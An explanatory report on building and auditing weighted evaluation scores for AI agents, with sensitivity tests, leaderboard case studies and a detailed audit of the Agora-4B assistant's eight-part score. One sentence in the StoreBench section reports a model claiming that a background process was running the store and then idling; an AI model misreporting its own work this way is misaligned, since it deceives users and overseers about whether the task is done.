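| Part | Weight | True pass rate | r² | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of statements | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 130 |
| Policy adherence | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 126 |
| Courtesy | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 44 |

Policy adherence has a smaller weight than truth but gets almost as many labels because its grader is much worse. A part that a reliable program checks needs no labels.

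If the errors are independent, this division gives the total a standard error of 1.7 points, only slightly better than the 1.8 from an equal split. The formula also requires pass rates and correlations that the shop can only estimate from a pilot sample. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that errors in a small pilot can make this method worse than an equal split. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using automatic scores to decide where to put human labels improved the estimates for 13 of 19 systems. Changes in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. An equal split is therefore a sensible starting point unless the parts clearly differ in weight or in the quality of their graders.

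The choice of runs within each part also affects the error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then drew 200 answers for labelling. Taking the same number from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because some groups contained very few answers. Taking answers in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points. Drawing at random from all the answers would have given about 2.8.

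Comparing six agents on three graded parts requires 18 sets of labels, or 540 labels at Arawjo's minimum of 30 per set. But one person can often judge all three parts after reading a run once, so people may need to read only 180 runs. If reading takes most of the time, labelling every part of each run is faster than choosing separate runs for each part.

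## Testing whether the ranking holds

A composite score depends on choices that another evaluator could reasonably have made differently. A sensitivity test recalculates the ranking under those other choices. The evaluator can reuse the results already collected without new runs, so only replacing the grader is expensive.

### What to report

The simplest result is how often the leader changes, meaning the share of alternative versions in which a different agent comes first.

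Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings, one pair of agents at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. For example, Mehta's six CLEAR agents form 15 pairs. Scaling all five dimensions by min-max, instead of only cost and latency, reverses 5 of those pairs, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

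Tau weights every pair equally, so a swap at the bottom of the ranking lowers it as much as a swap at the top. Because tau can stay high even when the top-ranked agent changes, the evaluator should report both tau and whether the top-ranked agent changed.

A rank interval is the range of places an agent occupies in, say, 95% of the versions. A buyer learns much more from "between first and fourth" than from "second". The evaluator should give separate intervals for changes in the weights and changes in the tasks, because running more tasks narrows only the interval for tasks.

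### The tests in order

Testing can start with the weights. If there are only a few sub-metrics, a grid can cover the possible weightings. Three weights in steps of 10 percentage points have 66 combinations. In the first example, Agent A was more accurate, while Agent B was much cheaper and slightly safer. B leads in 53 of the 66 combinations and A in 13. A finer grid would also locate the point where the order changes. If accuracy and safety keep their 5:3 ratio, B leads as long as cost has more than 11% of the weight.

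A grid grows from 1,001 combinations for five weights to 92,378 for ten. With more than a few sub-metrics, it is easier to draw weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which keeps them from being negative and makes them add up to 1. The parameter α controls how much the weights vary. A large α keeps them close to equal, and a small one often gives nearly all the weight to one or two sub-metrics. With α = 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, and Agent A wins 15% of the draws.

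Some of those draws are weights nobody would defend, such as 90% for cost. The evaluator can keep the draws near the published weights by giving each sub-metric its own α, equal to its published weight times a constant c. A weight w then has a standard deviation of

√(w(1 − w)/(c + 1))

With c = 50, a weight of 0.5 typically moves by 7 percentage points, and Agent A wins about 6% of the draws. That win rate depends on c, so the evaluator has to publish the value of c.

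The next test is to drop one sub-metric at a time and recalculate the totals. In CLEAR, with its own scaling rule and equal weights, dropping any one dimension leaves the order of the six agents unchanged. But cost and latency have a correlation of 0.98, so if only one is dropped, the other still supplies nearly the same information. Dropping both moves ReAct-GPT-o3 from second to last and Reflexion from last to second, and tau falls to −0.07. Closely correlated sub-metrics should therefore also be dropped as a group.

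The next test is to change the scaling method and the combining rule, first separately and then together. The two can interact, as geometric averaging and equal weights did in the responsible AI index.

The next test is to regrade the same saved runs, using the same prompts and a grader from another model family. If the ranking stays the same, that is only moderately reassuring, because different graders often make the same mistakes.

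Finally, bootstrap resampling of whole tasks, with all the agents' results on each task kept together, shows how much the ranking depends on which tasks are in the test.

### Three rankings that mostly held

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothing store through 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days, such as a supplier failing or demand suddenly dropping. The total score weights growth in the store's assets (business) at 0.7, shipping on time and handling returns (reliability) at 0.2, and attending to the store throughout (continuity) at 0.1. A program computes all three component scores. The last two columns show the totals under the published weights and under weights that favour reliability.

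| | Business | Reliability | Total, 0.7/0.2/0.1 | Total, 0.5/0.4/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |
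| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.777 |

The top four models and the last one kept their places under both sets of weights and when only business counted. No weights could have moved them. Every model got full marks for continuity, and the top four come in the same order on business as on reliability. Of the 21 pairs of models, only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can change places, when reliability has more than about 31% of the weight and continuity keeps its 10%.

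The comparison with people is less secure. People beat DeepSeek by 0.008, but would fall behind it if reliability had less than about 13% of the weight. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also replaced 3 of the 33 human results with later attempts, two of them by people who had received coaching. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead gives people a score of 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Opus.

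DeepSeek's first place also depends on which scenarios are included. Opus beat it in 4 of the 11, and would lead by 0.001 without the two scenarios where DeepSeek led Opus by the most. Based on the average scores for each scenario, resampling the scenarios would put Opus ahead about one time in nine.

A longer task changed the order much more. When the models ran the store for a full simulated year, Muse Spark rose from last to fifth and Gemini fell from fifth to last. Tau between the two rankings is only 0.52. In four of nine attempts, Gemini claimed that a background process was running the store and just waited. The year-long test also used different software around the models and different reasoning settings, so its length may not be the only cause of the change in order.

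*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on ten psychology experiments, which they took through a web browser. Completing the experiment counts for 15% of the score, accuracy for 35%, and human-like patterns of behaviour for 50%. The marks come from fixed statistical tests rather than an LLM grader. The models scored 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4, and their order was the same under three other sets of weights, including one that counted only the human-like patterns.

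Each model did each experiment ten times. When Fernandez and colleagues resampled these repeats 2,000 times, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first in every resample. Its lead is therefore not due to chance variation between repeats, though it could still depend on which experiments were chosen.

The treatment of unfinished sessions affected the ranking more than the weights did. Qwen3, the lowest-scoring model, often stopped early. Counting only sessions with enough data raised its score from 26.4 to 48.3 and moved it from fourth to third. A script that pressed random keys scored 31.3, higher than Qwen3's original score, largely because it always finished its sessions. If only human-like patterns count, Qwen3 scores 22.8 and the script scores 18.4. The order of the four models is robust to the weights, but whether Qwen3 scores higher than the random script depends on them.

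The third case is *FinTrace*, which tests 13 models on financial tasks and gives an LLM grader two thirds of the weight in its "unweighted" mean. The paper recalculated the ranking 12 times, nine times with a different sub-metric dropped, twice with the weights rebalanced and once with the median in place of the mean. No version reversed more than one of the 78 pairs of models, so tau never fell below 0.974, and the top three models were always the same.

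The original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 13 models ranked. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it as the grader, two pairs of models swapped places (τ = 0.949). The evidence for self-preference in Sonnet's grading is weak. GPT-5.4 overtook Sonnet for second place under the new grader, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.022 points, slightly more than either Claude model.

A harsher test is to leave out all six graded sub-metrics at once. According to the published scores, this reverses the order of 12 pairs of models and lowers tau to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 still leads and the same six models fill the top six places, but Llama 3.3 70B rises from 12th to 8th. The order in the lower half therefore depends on the grader. The new ranking is hardly better, though, because two of the three remaining sub-metrics reward using few steps and not repeating tool calls, which is easy for an agent that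 does very little.

### A leaderboard whose top places did not hold

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averages scores on six benchmarks for 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the leader under equal weights lost first place.

| α | Typical variation around the equal weight of 17% | Leader changed |
|---|---|---|
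| 10 | ±5 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 | ±7 | 19% |
| 1 | ±14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | ±29 | 63% |

Twenty-three different models came first in at least one draw with α = 1. Even changing the weights by about 5 points each displaced the top model in about one draw in eight.

Sha and Zhao then dropped MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose results correlate at 0.96 with those of BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. MMLU-Pro had added almost no separate information, but without it the leader fell to fourth place. Tau was still 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But in a list this long, a tau of 0.946 means that about 283,000 pairs of models swapped order, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

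Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found even larger changes at the top. They used a statistical model to estimate each LLM's general ability from its answers to individual questions, accounting for the LLM's size, how its developers had tuned it and who had submitted it. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% of the new ranking, although about 90% remained in the top tenth. Tau was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six was reversed.

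This is a much bigger change than new weights. General ability covers only what the six benchmarks have in common, so a model that is especially good at following instructions gets little credit for it. A buyer who needs that skill might reasonably prefer the original ranking. Both studies used the same leaderboard, so they aren't independent examples of an unstable ranking.

### Why some rankings are more stable

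The distance between agents matters most. To close a lead by moving weight from one sub-metric to another, the evaluator has to move

weight = lead / (leader's advantage on the sub-metric that loses weight − its advantage on the one that gains it)

Agent B leads Agent A by 4.5 points. It is 45 points ahead on cost and 12 behind on accuracy, so each percentage point of weight moved from cost to accuracy cuts its lead by 0.57 points, and moving about 8 percentage points produces a tie. A similar shift could erase Opus 5.5's one-point lead on the Intelligence Index v5. The models in the psychology experiments were at least 8 points apart, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of entries, many of them modified versions of the same few models. When so many scores are close, a small change in the totals is more likely to change the leader.

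The correlation between the sub-metrics also matters. If they all rank the agents in nearly the same order, the weights make little difference, as in the clothing store. If they conflict, no weighted total can represent them all well. Sha and Zhao prove that for two sub-metrics with a correlation of ρ, a weighted total's correlation with at least one of them can't exceed

√((1 + ρ)/2)

At ρ = 0.96, this limit is 0.99. Among 188 well-known models on the leaderboard, scores in mathematics and on a test of multi-step reasoning had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about 0.5 because larger models tend to be better at both. This gives a limit of 0.87.

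Overlap between benchmarks should by itself make a ranking more stable, but removing one of the overlapping benchmarks makes it less stable. Sha and Zhao attribute the unstable ranking to the overlap, not the removal. BBH and MMLU-Pro together had a third of the weight, and dropping MMLU-Pro left BBH with a fifth, so the skill they share counted for less.

Sha and Zhao also estimated how many independent ways the models' scores varied. They found about 1.6 among good but not outstanding models and 2.7 among the best. The best models have more varied strengths, which is probably a bigger reason why their order depends more on the weights than the order further down does.

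The range of weights tested also matters, and a claim that a ranking is "robust to the weights" means little without it. The clothing-store study compared three sets of weights and the psychology study four, all chosen by the researchers, whereas the leaderboard study drew thousands at random. A few hand-picked sets can easily miss the weights that would change the order. The clothing store's top four would have passed any test of this kind, but we know this from their separate scores, not from the three sets of weights.

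### When a stable ranking is wrong

Changing the weights doesn't change the grader's scores. Suppose the shop's grader overrates one agent by 10 points on each of truthfulness, clarity and courtesy. However the shop divides the weight among these three, the agent's weighted average across them will still be 10 points too high. A second grader will reveal the error only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

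A quality that nobody measured has a weight of zero in every version of the score. This is a risk for any index built from benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for these benchmarks. Epoch therefore gave models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

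Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the index. In October 2026, they also led on this work, but they averaged only 65%. Hong later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its staff, not even the two at the top of the index.

These tasks come from one organisation, and other employers may have different standards. But a sensitivity test on the index could not have revealed the shortfall, because new weights might have changed which model came first without showing how well any model gathers background information for a real assignment.

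Before the shop trusts its own ranking, it can run a similar check on 40 tasks that both leading agents attempted. It can hide the agents' names and scores and ask experienced staff which complete run they would rather get from a colleague on each task. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win 27 or more of the 40 comparisons only about 4% of the time. If the staff clearly prefer the agent with the lower total, the shop should ask them why, because their reasons may point to a missing sub-metric or a fault in the grader.

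## A worked audit: an eight-part score for a home assistant

*Plural Voices, Single Agent*, which Joydeep Chandra and Satyam Kumar Navneet published in October 2025, evaluates Agora-4B, a model built to serve a whole household. Its users include children, older adults and neurodivergent people, such as those with ADHD. In one test, set at midnight, a child wanted to play, one adult wanted to celebrate, another needed quiet and an older relative wanted everything switched off. Agora-4B had to answer all four and avoid a quarrel.

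Chandra and Navneet made Agora-4B by further training Qwen3 4B, an open model. They compared it with five other models on more than 1,000 queries and concluded that it matches, and often outperforms, models twice its size. Their evidence is a weighted total of eight scores, which they call axes.

### The axes and weights

| Axis | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Response accuracy | 0.25 | Correct meaning and completeness |
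| Trust and safety | 0.20 | Ethical, harmless replies |
| User adaptation | 0.15 | Fit to the type of user |
| Clarity and tone | 0.15 | Not defined separately |
| Hallucination detection | 0.10 | Invented content |
| Concurrency handling | 0.08 | Requests from several users at once |
| Relevance and coherence | 0.05 | Staying on topic, logical order |
| Linguistic quality | 0.02 | Grammar and readability |

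The paper doesn't justify these weights. It gives a short phrase for most axes, such as "critical for task success" for accuracy, but that doesn't explain why accuracy gets 0.25 instead of 0.40. Some of the relative weights are also hard to defend. Clarity and tone counts almost twice as much as concurrency, although Agora-4B exists to settle conflicting requests and 70% of the scenarios in the project's synthetic dataset involve several users at once.

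Users could have helped set the weights. Twelve people attended a design workshop and voted on which features to build. The study also found that users mainly valued autonomy, privacy, trust, empathy and fairness. No axis measures autonomy or privacy, so the score gives both a weight of zero.

The grader scores the text of a reply on all eight axes. In an example from *Agora-PVM*, the project's code repository, Agora-4B offers to dim the lights around a teenager's desk and turn them off elsewhere. A grader can judge from the text whether that compromise sounds fair, but it can't tell whether any light changed.

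### No check of the grader against people

The grader was Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, an open model that Chandra and Navneet trained further. It comes from a different family than the six models it graded, which lowers the risk of self-preference. But Chandra and Navneet don't compare its grades with human labels in either the paper or the repository.

Two figures in the paper could be mistaken for such a check. The Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7 comes from the analysis of themes in the user study. The average rating of 4.2 out of 5 comes from a ten-question survey of 36 users. They rated the app as a whole, including its video guides and family planner, so their answers can't show whether the grader scored any particular reply correctly. The users also came from only three families, and relatives who share an app may share opinions of it.

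Many papers have the same gap. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used an LLM grader and 16% compared one with people, so about two thirds of those that used one reported no comparison. In a subset that the reviewers read by hand, graders agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Several of Agora's axes resemble those two criteria.

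### A scaling rule that runs backwards

The evaluation converts each raw grade r to a score s from 0 to 100:

- s = 25r if r is 4 or less
- s = 10r if r is above 4 and no more than 10
- s = r if r is above 10

The rule seems intended to guess whether the grader used a scale of 0 to 4, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. But the same number can occur on all three, and the score falls sharply wherever the rule switches from one scale to the next.

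| Raw grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 75 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 11 | 85 |

Suppose the grader scores four replies 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Their correct average is 50 out of 100. The rule converts the grades to 50, 100, 60 and 80, so the average becomes 72.5 and the second-worst reply ranks first. On accuracy, raising the raw grade from 4 to 5 would lower a reply's total by 12.5 points.

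The rule does no harm if the grader always used a scale of 0 to 100 and never gave a grade of 10 or less. Some evidence suggests that the drop at 5 was rare, at least for clarity. LIGHT-IF 8B, one of the other models, averaged 99.30 on that axis, so at most 1.4% of its clarity scores could have been 50. But the paper doesn't state which scale the prompt requested or how many low grades the grader gave. A safer design would request one scale and reject any grade outside it.

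### Fallback scores

If the grader's output is missing or malformed, simple rules supply the scores instead. The paper gives details for four axes.

| Axis | Starting score | Adjustments | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response accuracy | 60 | +20 for sharing words with the query, +15 for sharing words with the expected answer, +5 for completeness | 50–100 |
| Trust and safety | 70 | Up to +30 for helpful or safety-related wording, −20 for harmful phrases | 60–100 |
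| Clarity and tone | 75 | Bonuses for length, structure and tone | 65–100 |
| Hallucination detection | 85 | Up to −30 for suspicious content | 60–100 |

A reply that only repeated the question could score 80 for accuracy. A harmful reply with enough safety-related wording could score 80 for trust and safety, while a harmless reply without it would get 70. The hallucination detector also flags phone numbers and web links as possible hallucinations, so giving an older user the correct number for a doctor could lower the score.

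The floors raise bad scores most. A reply at the floor on all four axes would average 57.5 under the published weights, which the paper labels "Neutral". A reply with no bonuses or penalties would average 69.6, just short of "Good".

The floors also compress the differences between models. Trust and safety should be able to move the total by 20 points, but its score can't fall below 60, so it can move the total by only 8. If the fallback replaces 30% of two models' grades with similar scores, the gap between the models shrinks by about 30%.

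To their credit, Chandra and Navneet call the fallback "intentionally generous", warn that it may hide critical failures, and list inflated scores as a threat to validity. But they don't report how often the fallback supplied the scores, so readers can't tell how serious the problem is.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) measures how much a fallback can change a score. It studies multiple-choice tests about images, in which a program has to work out which option a model chose. In MMAD, a test of spotting industrial defects, the program picks the option spelled most like the model's response if it finds no clear answer. The model Pixtral 12B needed this fallback for 29% of its answers. It scored 65.6% with the fallback and 44.4% when unclear answers counted as wrong. The fallback made no difference for three other models, which always answered in the expected format.

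Counting every unclear answer as wrong isn't fair either. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the unclear MMAD answers, and 17% of those answers stated the correct answer in words. A zero would be even less fair in Agora's case, because the malformed output comes from the grader, not the model being graded.

Other evaluations show how to report the problem:

- *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, gives the share of valid verdicts for each of its graders. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict for 99.50% of 21,600 responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.47%.
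- *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts unreadable verdicts as failures, and reports that none of its 72,620 verdicts was unreadable.
- *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a low and a high estimate. Gemini-Flash changed its verdict after a rewrite in 7.6% of cases if malformed verdicts are left out, and in 26.6% if each one counts as a change.

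The same method would work for Agora. The evaluator would calculate each total twice, with every missing grade set first to 0 and then to 100. If the grader failed on 0.2% of the replies, the two totals would differ by 0.2 points, which is more than the gap between the top two models.

### Missing axes and repeated runs

If a reply has no score on some axes, the formula rescales the remaining weights, as *Seclens* does. Without an accuracy score, for example, the weight of trust and safety rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The result is still called "total", but it measures how a reply sounds more than whether it is right.

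The evaluation also reports a completion percentage, the share of the eight axes that have a score. This counts all axes equally, so a total is 87.5% complete whether it is missing linguistic quality, which has 2% of the weight, or accuracy, which has 25%. Reporting the share of the total weight that the scored axes carry would be more informative.

It is unclear how often this reweighting applied. Elsewhere, the paper states that the fallback rules take over completely when a field is missing, which would leave no axis empty. An auditor would need the code or the saved grades to find out which rule took priority.

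The evaluation can grade each reply several times and average the results. But it also switches off random sampling, so the grader gives the same output for the same input, and the average is no more accurate than a single grade. The computing time would be better used for more queries or a second grader.

### Recovering the missing scores

The main results table gives totals for six models but scores for only five axes. It leaves out accuracy, hallucination and concurrency, which together carry 43% of the weight. The paper also covers these three in a chart, and a reader can estimate their average from the table. For Agora-4B, the five published axes contribute

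0.15 × 96.40 + 0.02 × 94.40 + 0.05 × 88.67 + 0.15 × 81.75 + 0.20 × 92.45 = 51.53

Its total is 85.27, so the other three axes must average (85.27 − 51.53) / 0.43 = 78.5. This assumes that the total follows the published formula and that no scores were missing.

| Model | Total | Weighted average of the five published axes | Implied average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT-IF 8B | 85.46 | 91.5 | 77.4 |
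| Agora-4B | 85.27 | 90.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.83 | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.06 | 89.2 | 77.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 81.08 | 86.2 | 74.2 |
| Mellum 4B Base | 79.51 | 84.6 | 72.7 |

Every model does much worse on the three omitted axes than on the five published ones. A reader who saw only the published scores, most of them above 85, would overrate the models.

LIGHT-IF has the highest total, but its 0.19-point lead over Agora-4B is effectively a tie. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 15 points across queries, the standard error over 1,000 queries is about 0.5 points. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from clarity to relevance would also close the gap. The table is therefore consistent with the claim that Agora-4B keeps up with a model twice its size, to the extent that the grader is reliable.

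The comparison with Qwen3 4B is more informative because Agora-4B is that model with extra training. Agora-4B's total is 0.44 points higher, but the five published axes account for only 0.02 of this. The rest comes from the three axes that the table omits. Among the published axes, trust and safety improved by 2.5 points, while clarity fell by 2.45 and user adaptation by 1.4. The fall in user adaptation is a concern for a model meant to suit each member of a household, although it is small enough to be chance.

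In the table, Agora-4B ranks fourth of six on both clarity and user adaptation, although it is described in a caption as being in the top three on every metric. Those two metrics together have 30% of the weight. It ranks first on relevance and linguistic quality, which have 7%.

The paper gives the weighted formula for the total, but later describes the same total as the average of 25 parameters. The two descriptions can't both be right. If the second is right, the implied averages in the last column are meaningless and the eight weights did not affect the ranking.

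### Two models that were unsuited to the test

An auditor can test a score on systems that should clearly fail, and Agora's evaluation happens to include two. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B detects risks in other models' text, and IBM says to use it only to produce yes-or-no verdicts from a set template. JetBrains built Mellum to complete code, and the version tested had no further training for other tasks.

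Neither model could do the job. Both did not answer when asked for attractions in Paris that suit teenagers, and Chandra and Navneet report that both hallucinated in the household tests. Yet their total scores are 81.08 and 79.51, well inside the range the paper calls "Good". Both score above 85 for relevance and coherence, and their totals are only about 4 to 6 points below the best model's.

Few examples were published, and the two models may have done better on other queries. But a useful score should put a code-completion tool far below a working assistant. The fallback's minimum scores would explain the narrow range, and so would a lenient grader. Knowing how often the fallback was used would help show which explanation is right.

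These two models also weaken the paper's case that a single agent works better than several. Chandra and Navneet built teams from Granite, Qwen2.5, LIGHT-IF and Mellum, with each model serving one type of user. Their four arrangements scored between 82.60 and 84.47, all below Agora-4B. But half the models in every team were unsuited to conversation. LIGHT-IF alone also beat all four teams, so the results may reflect weak team members more than any drawback of using several agents. A fairer test would have used four copies of Agora-4B, each with instructions for one type of user.

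The paper's headline figures also need checking. Its abstract reports that Agora-4B had no safety violations, compared with 7% for multi-agent systems. The repository gives the same two figures but attributes the 7% to Qwen2.5 alone. The introduction gives 1.5% against 4.2%. The repository also lists 3% violations for LIGHT-IF, although LIGHT-IF scores slightly higher than Agora-4B for trust and safety in the paper. These figures may come from different tests, but a reader cannot tell which test produced which figure.

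### An audit checklist

Most of these problems are visible only because Chandra and Navneet published their weights, scaling rule and fallback scores. An evaluation that reveals none of this may have the same faults, so an auditor should treat missing details as a weakness too. These questions apply to any weighted score:

1. **Coverage:** Does every quality that matters for the decision have a sub-metric, and does the grader see the evidence it needs?
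2. **Weights:** Did the builders give reasons for the weights before they saw the results?
3. **Scaling:** Does a better raw grade always produce a better score? Try the lowest and highest grades and the values on each side of every threshold.
4. **Human labels:** Did people judge the same outputs as the grader, separately for each sub-metric?
5. **Missing grades:** How often did the grader fail to return a usable grade, what replaced it, and how far apart are the totals if each missing grade counts as 0 or as 100?
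6. **Bad inputs:** What does the score give an empty reply, a reply that repeats the question, and a harmful reply in a caring tone?
7. **Arithmetic:** Do the published parts and weights reproduce the total? If some parts are missing, what would they have to average?
8. **Margin:** Is the gap between the leading agents larger than the likely error?
9. **Unfit systems:** Does a system that plainly can't do the job score far below the others?
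10. **Consistency:** Do the abstract, the tables and the code repository give the same figures for the same comparison?
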